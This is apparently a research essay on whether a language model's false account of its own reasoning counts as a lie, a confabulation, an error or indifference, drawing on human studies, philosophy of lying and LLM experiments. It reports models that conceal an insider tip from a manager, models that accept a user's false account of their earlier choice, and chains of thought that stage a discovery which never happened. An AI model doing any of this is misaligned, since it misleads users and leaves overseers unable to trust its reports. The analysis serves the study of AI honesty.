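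This resembles rationalization in a language model, because an overall verdict shapes the reasons, which the speaker then presents as the source of the verdict. The pattern wasn't general, though, since students who saw the friendly version denied any influence in either direction.

People can also be wrong about when they formed an opinion. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' views on busing to integrate schools. They later put some of the students in discussion groups with a confederate who argued persuasively for the other side. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. When the researchers asked them to recall their original opinion, they remembered opposing busing all along, even though they knew the researchers would check this against their earlier answers. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion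 remembered their views accurately.

*A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* (Bear and Bloom, 2016) describes the closest human parallel to a model's report about order. Participants saw five white circles and were asked to choose one in their heads before one turned red. They then reported whether they had chosen the red circle, had chosen another, or had run out of time. A computer picked the red circle at random, so people who chose beforehand should have matched it 20% of the time. According to Bear's Scientific American article *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will*, participants said they had chosen the red circle more than 30% of the time when it turned red very quickly. With longer delays, the figure fell close to 20%.

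Bear and Bloom suggest that the red circle sometimes attracted a person's attention, and so their choice, before they were conscious of the change. The person then experienced the choice as coming first. If a share f of the choices went to the red circle for this reason and the rest were random, the rate of reported successes would be:

p = f + (1 − f)/5

A rate of 30% gives f = 0.125, so on this simple model the illusion affected only about one choice in eight, even when the circle changed quickly. A general habit of claiming success doesn't explain the pattern, because it should also raise the rate at long delays. Random button-pressing doesn't explain it either, because Bear and Bloom found the effect again with two options, where random answers would give the expected 50%.

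Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, tested whether attention was responsible for the effect. They showed 25 students two white circles that changed colour at the same moment, one of them to red. The effect disappeared when nothing drew attention to either circle. It returned in a second group when two bars flashed beside the red circle. If attention was responsible, flashing the bars beside the other circle should have made participants report choosing the red one less often than chance at short delays, but it didn't. Shen and colleagues suggest that being asked about the red circle had already directed some attention to it.

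Another possible explanation is that people who hadn't chosen the red circle may have been quicker to say that they had run out of time, and the researchers left those trials out. In Shen and colleagues' first experiment, this removed 38% of trials at the shortest delay but only 0.5% at the longest, so it could have produced a bias at the same delays where Bear and Bloom found one. But no bias appeared when both circles changed colour, even though participants could also say then that they had run out of time, which counts against this explanation.

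It is still uncertain whether the participants were wrong about the order. According to Shen and colleagues, Bear and Bloom acknowledged that people might have finished choosing in time but not fully stored the choice in memory, so the red circle altered what they remembered. They would then have been right that they chose first but wrong about which circle. The experiments on attention don't exclude this, because attention might affect a half-formed memory as well as a half-formed choice.

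Even if Bear and Bloom's interpretation is right, their participants made the opposite error from the one in the 221 example. They placed a choice before an event that had influenced it, so the choice seemed earlier than it was. The students who changed their minds about busing did something similar over a week or two. A model that presents an early "no" as the result of its divisions makes the decision seem later than it was. The human results show that a sincere report about order can be wrong, but they don't predict this mistake.

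### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

A theory by the philosopher Peter Carruthers could explain errors in both directions. He argues, most fully in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), that people have no direct access to their own judgments and decisions. They are directly aware only of sensory material, including mental images and inner speech. They work out what they think from this material, their behaviour and their circumstances, using the same mental faculty they use to understand other people. Because the process is quick and unconscious, its results feel like direct knowledge. People usually know their own minds better than others do because they have more evidence, such as their inner speech.

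On this theory, everyone interprets evidence about themselves all the time, and a person who confabulates does so with misleading evidence. For example, they take the face on a card as evidence that they chose it. An error about order can therefore be in either direction, depending on what the evidence suggests, and a model's transcript always suggests that the reasoning came first.

The main rival view is that people can observe some of their thoughts directly, and interpret themselves only when they can't. Evidence that people sometimes confabulate doesn't rule this out. Carruthers replies that people can't tell from the inside whether they are observing or interpreting, and that supporters of the rival view need to explain when each happens. The reports of participants who remembered a smile on the face they had really chosen don't show which view is right, because a remembered smile is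 a mental image, and Carruthers accepts that people can access mental images directly.

The theory is about human minds, and language models may work differently. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words suggests that a model's account of what it meant to say can depend on earlier activations as well as on the text. If the model used a stored intention to produce that account, it did more than interpret its transcript.

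### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu also ran a choice blindness test on 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read 200 pairs of AI-written replies, picked the better one in each pair and explained why. The user's next message began "Great, so you preferred Response", followed by the letter of the reply the model had rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger. Wu left the model's first answer unchanged in the conversation, so only the user's description of it was false.

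For comparison, Wu used the same message with the correct letter. In another condition, the user described the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Finally, Wu repeated the false message after asking the models to give only the letter of their choice, with no reasons.

| The model's first answer | What the user said next | How often models went along with it |
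|---|---|---|
| Choice and reasons | It had preferred the other reply | At most 1.5% of the time in nine models, 4.1–33.0% in six |
| Choice only | It had preferred the other reply | Significantly more often in four models, less often in one, almost never in six |
| Choice and reasons | The other reply is much better, so reconsider | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |

The largest rise Wu gives a figure for was in DeepSeek-R1, which accepted the false description 1.5% of the time when its reasons were in the conversation and 51.7% when they weren't. Most of the models showed no such rise, although Wu writes in the abstract that removing earlier reasoning makes choice blindness "surge" to over 50%. Wu concludes that some models detect the false description by comparing it with their earlier text, without genuinely monitoring themselves.

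That conclusion is reasonable for models that reject the false description, since rereading the conversation is enough to do so. It doesn't explain why R1 accepted the description. Even without the reasons, the conversation contained the letter R1 had chosen, so R1 had the information it needed to object. It may have lacked only a written argument that was hard to reconcile with agreeing with the user. Wu also removed R1's hidden chain of thought, so the "reasoning" in this experiment is the justification R1 gave in its reply. The results therefore don't show whether R1 could have accessed the thinking that led to its choice.

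A model that goes along with the user isn't always misremembering its choice. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply unhelpful and repetitive. When the user said the model had preferred that reply, it wrote "Choice: A" and praised the reply as focused and clear. It may have been making a new choice to suit the user, without claiming anything about the old one. This is even clearer in the condition where the user asked the model to reconsider, because changing an answer under pressure involves no false claim about the earlier answer.

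Wu reports that models were more likely to accept the false description when their preference was weak, as one might expect in people. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with human annotators' choice, and a model can be quite certain of an answer that annotators reject.

### Where the comparison fails

Models and people both give fluent reasons for choices they didn't make, and these reasons can look just like genuine ones. This similarity between models and people is weak evidence that the same process produces the reasons in both, since models learned to explain themselves from human writing, which presumably includes plenty of confabulation.

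The tasks also differ because a model can usually still read its earlier text, whereas Johansson and colleagues' participants had only their memory to compare with the card. If they had written down "the blonde woman, because of her smile", they would presumably have caught many more of the swaps, but that would not have been evidence of introspection. The nine models that almost never accepted Wu's false description had their earlier text to compare it with.

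Seeing its earlier answer can also change how a model judges that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Part of the gap may come from the message telling Gemma about the replacement, which could have prompted it to reconsider. Still, if a model says it was sure about 221 from the start, its confidence may come partly from seeing "not prime" in the text.

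Kumaran and colleagues could also test Gemma in ways that are impossible with people. They read its confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it gave to the two options, and the model kept no memory of this. A person who is asked how sure they are can remember what they said and try to stay consistent with it. The researchers also put each question to the model in 36 versions of the experiment, each time with no memory of the others, whereas a person can see a question for the first time only once.

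Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced their shoppers as a group, but they couldn't have one shopper choose again with the stockings in a different order. A researcher can restore a language model's exact state before the choice, change one thing, and see how often the answer changes. The researcher can also alter the activations without changing the text, which would be like changing what Johansson and colleagues' participants had intended without changing the cards.

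## When a false account of one's reasoning is a lie and when it is a confabulation

A shopper who was swayed by the position of a pair of stockings in the row but credited its quality gave a false account of their choice, though few people would call it a lie. Suppose a model is asked whether 221 is prime and settles on "no" as soon as it reads the question. It then writes some divisions and tells the user, "I worked through the possible divisors and found that 13 goes into it, so 221 isn't prime." The arithmetic is right, but the model didn't find the answer that way. Whether this is a lie depends partly on what the model represents about its own past as it writes, and partly on how lying is defined, which philosophers still dispute.

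### What a lie requires

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying. Under this definition, a person lies if they believe a statement is false and make it to someone else, intending that person to believe it is true.

On this definition a lie has to be a statement, so nobody can lie by leaving something out. A model that doesn't mention a professor's remark in its reasoning may mislead its reader, but it hasn't lied by omitting it. Some writers count deliberately withholding information as lying, which makes lying much the same as intentional deception.

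The second condition concerns what the speaker believes, not what is true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. A model could do the same if it believed it had recognised 221 at once but said it had worked the answer out, when in fact it had. So a probe that shows when the answer formed can't by itself show whether the model lied.

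Hidden reasoning may not meet the addressee condition, because it may not be addressed to anyone. A false statement made only to oneself could at most be what Kant called an internal lie. But some models may expect a monitor to read what they write. Mahon describes a comparable case in which two criminals who know that the FBI is tapping their phone discuss a false pick-up time to deceive the agents. On the traditional definition they aren't lying to the agents, because they are talking to each other, but other philosophers would call it a lie.

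Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. In Thomas Carson's example, a student who cheated tells the dean that he didn't. He knows the dean won't believe him, but he also knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. He isn't trying to deceive anyone, yet many people would say he is lying. Carson therefore drops the requirement. On his definition, a liar makes a false statement that he doesn't believe, in a context where he vouches for its truth. Roy Sorensen defines lying more simply as asserting what one doesn't believe. Fallis, in *Lying and Deception*, argues that the standard definition fails even for lies that are meant to deceive.

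On Carson's definition, a model could lie without aiming to mislead anyone. It would only have to give an account it didn't believe while vouching for what it said, as it plausibly does when a user asks, "How did you get that?" Carson also allows that a speaker lies if they merely lack the belief that their statement is true. Seana Shiffrin agrees that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no view on whether it is true. A model with no belief about the order of events would then lie whenever it said it had worked out the answer. The traditional definition is more useful here because it separates such a model from one that knows its account is false.

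### False accounts given in good faith

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) says that people confabulate when they tell a story that they sincerely believe but that the relevant evidence doesn't support. She adds that someone who knows the story is untrue or poorly supported is instead engaged in a form of lying or deceit. One of her examples is Henry, a man with brain damage who says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he came to have four children in that time, he says they are adopted. He defends his first claim with a second, much as Claude Opus 4.1 made up a reason for having meant to say "bread".

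Neurologists first used "confabulation" for false reports about memories. Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction: What is confabulation?*, argues that falsity is the wrong test. A patient with severe amnesia who says it is Tuesday may happen to be right, but he has no better grounds for saying so than he had for the wrong days he gave earlier. In Hirstein's definition, a person confabulates if she makes a claim, believes it, is confident of it, has poor grounds for it, and doesn't know that her grounds are poor but should. This emphasis on grounds matches Lindsey's requirement that a self-report depend on the state it describes. A model that says "I worked it out" after every answer has poor grounds for saying so, even when the claim is true.

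By "should know", Hirstein means that a person whose brain was checking its own claims properly would not have made the claim. In the comments on the blog post *Confabulatory explanations*, Bortolotti says that she and Rochelle Cox answered him with a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". If someone has no way of finding out that their grounds are poor, it is odd to say that they should know. The same doubt applies to models. A model whose early "no" is still readable in its activations might be at fault for not using it. If the chat system has deleted the point where the "no" formed, the model has nothing to check, and its false account might not be a confabulation by Hirstein's definition. Bortolotti's definition has no such condition, so it covers both models.

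Lack of access doesn't make a false account inevitable, though. According to Hirstein, many patients whose brain damage affects only memory freely admit that they can't remember. Confabulation also requires a failure in the processes that would normally catch a bad answer. A model without access to its earlier state could likewise reply that it can't tell how it reached its answer.

### What a chain of thought asserts

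To ask whether a model believes its account, we first need to know what the account claims. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who each choose the pair of stockings on the right and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so she is right about her reason even though the pair wasn't the brightest. Roberto chose it because of its position and doesn't know this, so he is confabulating. Swati was also swayed by position, but she thinks the interviewer wants to know what is good about her choice. She is offering a justification, though a bad one, and makes no claim about what caused her to choose.

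A chain of thought can be read in Roberto's way or in Swati's. "13 × 17 = 221, so 221 isn't prime" gives a reason to accept the answer. The "so" marks logical support and implies nothing about when anyone reached the conclusion. Mathematicians usually know what they are going to prove before they write out the proof, and this isn't considered deceptive. "I worked through the possible divisors and found that 13 goes into it" is different because it describes a sequence of events that ended with the finding.

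Much of what models write falls between lies and confabulations. A model might write, "Let me check. 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't… 13 does!" It never says it started without an answer, but a reader will naturally assume it did. Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a palter. In Mahon's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she was on a date with him the night before. By the traditional definition Mary isn't lying, though she is trying to deceive John. A minority of philosophers would call it a lie because she deliberately implies something she believes is false.

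What readers may infer also depends on what they asked for. If a teacher tells a model to work out whether 221 is prime without relying on memory, even a bare list of divisions implies that the model did so. The same list doesn't imply this if a pupil asked for a demonstration of how to test a number.

Current tests of deception are poorly suited to catching true statements that mislead. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 benchmarks by whether they test for false content, omissions, or true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. All 50 test for false content and nine test for omissions. Only three cover misleading truths at all, and none focuses on them. A chain of thought containing only correct divisions would pass most of these tests, even if it led the reader to believe wrongly that the model did the divisions before reaching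 its answer.

### Indifference to the truth

Some speakers believe neither that what they say is true nor that it is false. *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) discusses an anecdote in which Fania Pascal tells the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she feels like a dog that has been run over. Wittgenstein replies with disgust that she doesn't know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, he objects that she isn't trying to get it right, not that she is lying or mistaken.

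In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt takes this indifference to how things really are as the essence of bullshit. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead others away from it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true or false, and he hides that he isn't trying to report the facts. Frankfurt adds that people can't avoid bullshit when circumstances require them to talk about things they don't know. A model that has learned to answer every question, including questions about its own processing, is often in that position. Frankfurt also rejects the idea that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know, and ends by calling sincerity itself bullshit.

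Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to language models and distinguish two kinds. As Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. Only the hard kind comes close to lying. In its review of Frankfurt's book, The New Republic describes the bullshitter as a liar "at the meta-level" because he has to mask his indifference to the truth, which someone who produces soft bullshit does not do.

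Confabulation and indifference can produce the same sentence, but the model's other behavior should differ. Suppose a model says that 221 isn't prime and falsely believes it got this answer by dividing by 13. If the user points out a mistake in the division, the model should become less sure of its answer, at least until it has checked. It should also say, when asked in other ways, that it had no answer before the division. If the model wrote "I worked it out" only because answers to such questions usually begin that way, it needn't do either.

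### Deceiving oneself

A speaker could also believe a false account because they have a motive to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes self-deception, at a minimum, as acquiring and keeping a false belief against the evidence because of a motive or emotion, perhaps while showing some awareness of the truth. On the traditional view, people deceive themselves in the same way they deceive others, which leads to two paradoxes. The person would have to believe something and its opposite at once, and be fooled by a trick they knew they were playing.

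Some philosophers avoid the paradoxes of self-deception by spreading the process over time. In one example, an official destroys the records of her own wrongdoing and plants false ones, expecting to forget doing so. A year later she reads the false records and believes she is innocent. Chat systems that delete a model's reasoning could have a similar effect without the model planning it. If a model lied about its reasoning in a reply, and the system then deleted the reasoning in which it had noted the truth, the model might later repeat the false account in good faith, and so would no longer be lying.

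On Alfred Mele's account, people deceive themselves if, roughly, a motive biases how they treat the evidence and so leads them to a false belief, although their evidence favours the opposite and they are aware that the opposite may well be true. They need not intend to deceive themselves or hold two contradictory beliefs. A similar case would be a model whose trained tendency to agree with people leads it to defer to a professor, misjudge the division by 13, and end up representing 221 as prime, though it is doubtful whether such a tendency is a motive in Mele's sense. In any case, self-deception explains how a speaker came to hold a false belief. If they then tell others what they believe, they aren't lying, so their statement counts as an error or a confabulation.

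### Why awareness matters, and why it isn't enough

One argument is that whether a false account is a lie depends entirely on awareness. In the example, two models write the same sentence about 221. Both had settled on "no" before dividing, but only one represents that it already had the answer. On the traditional definition, a liar must believe that their statement is false. This statement is about the order of the model's own states, so a model can believe it false only if it represents something about those states. The other model doesn't, so it can't be lying.

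This seems right, with two qualifications. A model that represents that it remembered 221 from lists of numbers that look prime has enough to know that it didn't find the answer by dividing, even if it doesn't represent that the answer came before the reasoning. The argument also relies on the traditional definition of lying. Carson and Shiffrin count more statements as lies, but even on their view a model that sincerely believed its account would not be lying.

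Awareness is therefore necessary for a lie in the traditional sense, but it isn't sufficient. A mathematics teacher at the blackboard says, "Does 7 go into it? No. What about 13? Aha!" She already knows the answer, but she isn't lying, because she is acting out its discovery to help the class follow. Mahon discusses a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor, "Madam is not at home." If the servant expects the visitor to understand this as a polite way of saying that it isn't a good time, he isn't lying either. A model that writes out a discovery it didn't make might be doing what the teacher does. If it knew the account was false, it would be lying only if it used the account to mislead.

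### A four-question test

These distinctions can be put as four questions about any account a model gives of how it reached an answer:

1. Was the answer already fixed before the reasoning?
2. Does the model say or imply that it wasn't?
3. Does the model represent the true order while it writes?
4. Does that representation help cause the false account because the account will mislead the reader?

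If the answer to the first question is "no", then "I worked it out" is true, at least about the order. The model could still make the opposite error by claiming it knew the answer at once, in which case the remaining questions would apply with the order reversed. The table assumes that the model had settled on its answer of "no" before it divided 221 by anything.

| Outcome | Does the model say or imply that the divisions came first? | Does it represent that "no" came first? | Where the false account comes from |
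|---|---|---|---|
| Honest justification | No | Yes or no | There is no false account |
| Error | Yes | Usually not | Relevant evidence that the model misreads, or a slip in the choice of words |
| Confabulation | Yes | No | A sincere belief with no proper basis in how the model got its answer |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes or no | Habit or style, whatever the order was |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | The model's awareness of the true order, used to mislead |

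If the model writes only "221 isn't prime, because 13 × 17 = 221", it has given an honest justification. It doesn't matter whether the model could have reported that it knew the answer first, since it made no claim about which came first. The justification would still be honest if the model added, "I recognised this number, but here is how to check it."

Suppose the model writes that it worked through the divisors and found 13. This report is an error if the model used real evidence about its earlier state but misread it. For example, it might retrieve a trace of the early "no" and classify it as a suspicion when the answer was already fixed. Its report would then depend on the right state and still be wrong. A person makes the same kind of mistake when they remember having a hunch but underestimate how firmly they held it.

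The account is a confabulation if the model instead rereads its transcript, sees the divisions above the answer, and comes to believe that they produced it. The transcript would show the same order whether the model reached its answer before or after the divisions, so it doesn't justify that belief. If asked when it first thought that 221 wasn't prime, the model would sincerely answer that it was when it got to 13.

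In the case of indifference, the model writes "I worked through the possible divisors" because such explanations usually start that way. It may have no representation of whether its answer or its reasoning came first, or it may have a correct one that doesn't affect the sentence. If a researcher could reverse that representation without changing anything else, the model would write the same words. The model may therefore know that "no" came first and still not be lying.

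For the last outcome, suppose the teacher gives marks only for answers that the model works out. The model represents that it recognised 221 and that the teacher would give it no marks for this. To make the teacher believe that it worked through the divisors, it says that it did. It would have less reason to say this if the teacher already knew that it had recognised the number. In this case, the model's knowledge that its answer came first helps produce the false account, through the effect the account is expected to have on the teacher.

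Separating error, confabulation and indifference requires checking whether the model believes its account and what that belief rests on, which the four questions don't cover. The test can also give mixed results, since a phrase might come partly from habit and partly from an aim to mislead. Shi and colleagues similarly treat deception in general as a scale, from "behavioural" deception at the low end, where misleading outputs are a side effect of training, to "strategic" deception at the high end. They put unfaithful chains of thought at the low end, arguing that training rewarded plausible explanations rather than accurate ones. To call a case strategic, they require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. These conditions are close to what a "yes" to the fourth question requires.

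### From a false sentence to an aim to mislead

Shkolnikov describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to write that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will trade and won't admit it. He uses this example to show that an output can look deceptive even when nothing in the system chose it for its effect on anyone. Besides deferred commitment, the mistake his guessing game illustrates, he identifies three ways researchers can read too much into such outputs.

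The system may randomly pick an unlikely token, so the answer a model writes may not be the one it gave the highest probability. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a log containing seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. In most cases the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. Where they didn't (123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen), about one sampled answer in five was false. When a random selector with no access to the log picked the answers instead, about 53% were false, although the models gave the true answer a higher probability in most cases.

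In the 221 example, a model might give "I recognised this number" a probability of 80% and "I worked through the divisors" 20%, and the system might pick the second by chance. This would be a slip, which counts as an error in the table. But the model would then continue from those words and could describe in detail a search that never happened, so a chance selection would have led to a long false account in the finished reply.

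A model may really prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone, such as being wrong or favouring one wording whatever the facts are. To test whether the preference is linked to misleading someone, Shkolnikov used a story in which a trading system called Alpha receives a tip about a merger, trades on it, and reports to a manager called Amy. The model, playing Alpha, had to say whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version Amy knew nothing about the source of the trade, and in the other she had already seen the tip. Nothing in the story rewarded or punished either answer.

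The models' preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when Amy didn't already know. A model that was indifferent to its reader's beliefs should not have shown this difference. The averages hide a strong dependence on wording, however:

| How the question was framed | Rise in Gemma's preference for concealment | Rise in Qwen's preference for concealment |
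|---|---|---|
| Positively | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negatively | 8 points | 1 point |

The version of the story in which Amy knew also had to repeat that Alpha had received the information early, and this reminder alone might have made a truthful "yes" more likely. Shkolnikov's follow-up on how the wording of Amy's beliefs affected the result was inconclusive. So the experiment is some evidence that a reader's ignorance can make a model more likely to conceal information, but it doesn't cleanly measure the size of that effect.

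Attempts to link concealment to a particular gain were less successful. The models concealed more when Shkolnikov told them that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. If they were pursuing that objective, telling them about it should have reduced concealment when concealment cost Alpha its gains. Instead, concealment still rose slightly (by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen, with positively framed questions). The objective evidently changed the models' behaviour, but they did not consistently pursue it. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had properly represented the payoffs fell below his standard.

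The last distinction is between deceptive behaviour and the source of its aim. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but someone else devised the deception. To see how much the prompt contributed, Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The added instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned first, they had usually stated their answer before he measured their preference, so he cut the reasoning off before the first sentence that revealed the answer. The instruction still raised the preference by 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. Models that conceal without instructions may have learned the strategy in training, so he does not draw a conclusion about its source.

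Where the objective came from matters more for blame than for whether something is a lie. An employee who lies because the boss told them to is still lying, and Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. If a prompt told a model to hide that it had recognised 221, and the model did so because the user would then be misled, the answer to the fourth question would still be "yes". But it would be wrong to conclude that the model had developed its own aim to deceive people.

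None of these experiments concerns the order of an answer and its reasons. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result, which is that internal signals of knowingly false statements also separated answers that a hint had changed from answers it had not. That result, however, concerns what a model later says about outside help.

### Whether models believe or assert anything

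All of this assumes that a model can believe and assert things, which some researchers deny. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part "all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters that could hold beliefs of its own. On this view, the characters can still have beliefs and intentions, so honest error can still be distinguished from deception, as a difference between the characters being played. A chatbot that gives out-of-date information is playing an honest character who believes what a well-informed person would have believed at an earlier date. One that says something false "deliberately" is playing a deceptive character. In a footnote to a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that this framing lets people use human terms for models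 "with a degree of impunity".

On this view, when a model writes that it worked out that 221 isn't prime, it may be playing a competent assistant who does sums when asked. That character is sincere and, within the role, did work out the answer. The claim is false only as a description of the network that produced the text. The lie described earlier would need a character who recognised the number and pretends otherwise. Either character could produce the same words, so a researcher would still need evidence of what the model was doing when it wrote them.

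Hicks and colleagues reject the term "lying" for another reason. They argue that programs such as ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth, because their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact, whether or not it is accurate. They also reject "hallucinating" and think "bullshitting" describes the programs better. That description is plausible for a stock phrase such as "I worked it out", which a model might write in any case, but it fits the evidence less well as a claim about everything models write. Shkolnikov's models mostly preferred the true answer about the log, and how readily they concealed the tip changed with what the reader knew. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a system can respond to the truth without caring about it. That wouldn't show that models can't lie, because a liar also needs only to keep track of the truth and use it.

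Those who attribute beliefs to models usually do so on functional grounds. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) answer the objection that language models don't act in the world by arguing that using language is a complex behaviour. They also consider the philosopher Jerry Fodor's stricter view that beliefs are internal states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. An early "no" on 221 can be true or false, and steering experiments give some reason to think that such states have effects. It is less clear whether they behave enough like beliefs to meet the last condition. A con artist who stays in character still leaves the victim with a false belief, and Park and colleagues reply to the objection about role play that it "does little to change the basic dynamics of deception".

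Park and colleagues therefore define deception without mentioning the system's mind, as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Shi and colleagues adopt a similar definition. This approach works well for assessing harm, since a user who wrongly thinks the divisions produced the answer may trust it for the wrong reason, whatever the model represented. But it can't separate a lie from a confabulation, because both can leave users with the same false belief. Telling them apart requires the third and fourth questions, which concern representations and their effects. Someone who thinks machines have no beliefs can still ask these questions and describe a "yes" to both as the functional equivalent of a lie.

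A model's apparent beliefs are less stable than a person's, which complicates any test of the fourth question. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, find it useful to treat a system as having beliefs when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, an approach known as the intentional stance. They warn that this is harder with language models than with people or animals, because changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. If a researcher tells the model that its reader has already seen a probe's reading of the early "no", the model might become less likely to say that it worked the answer out. That could be because it no longer has a reason to mislead, or because it took the new information as a cue to play a more candid character.
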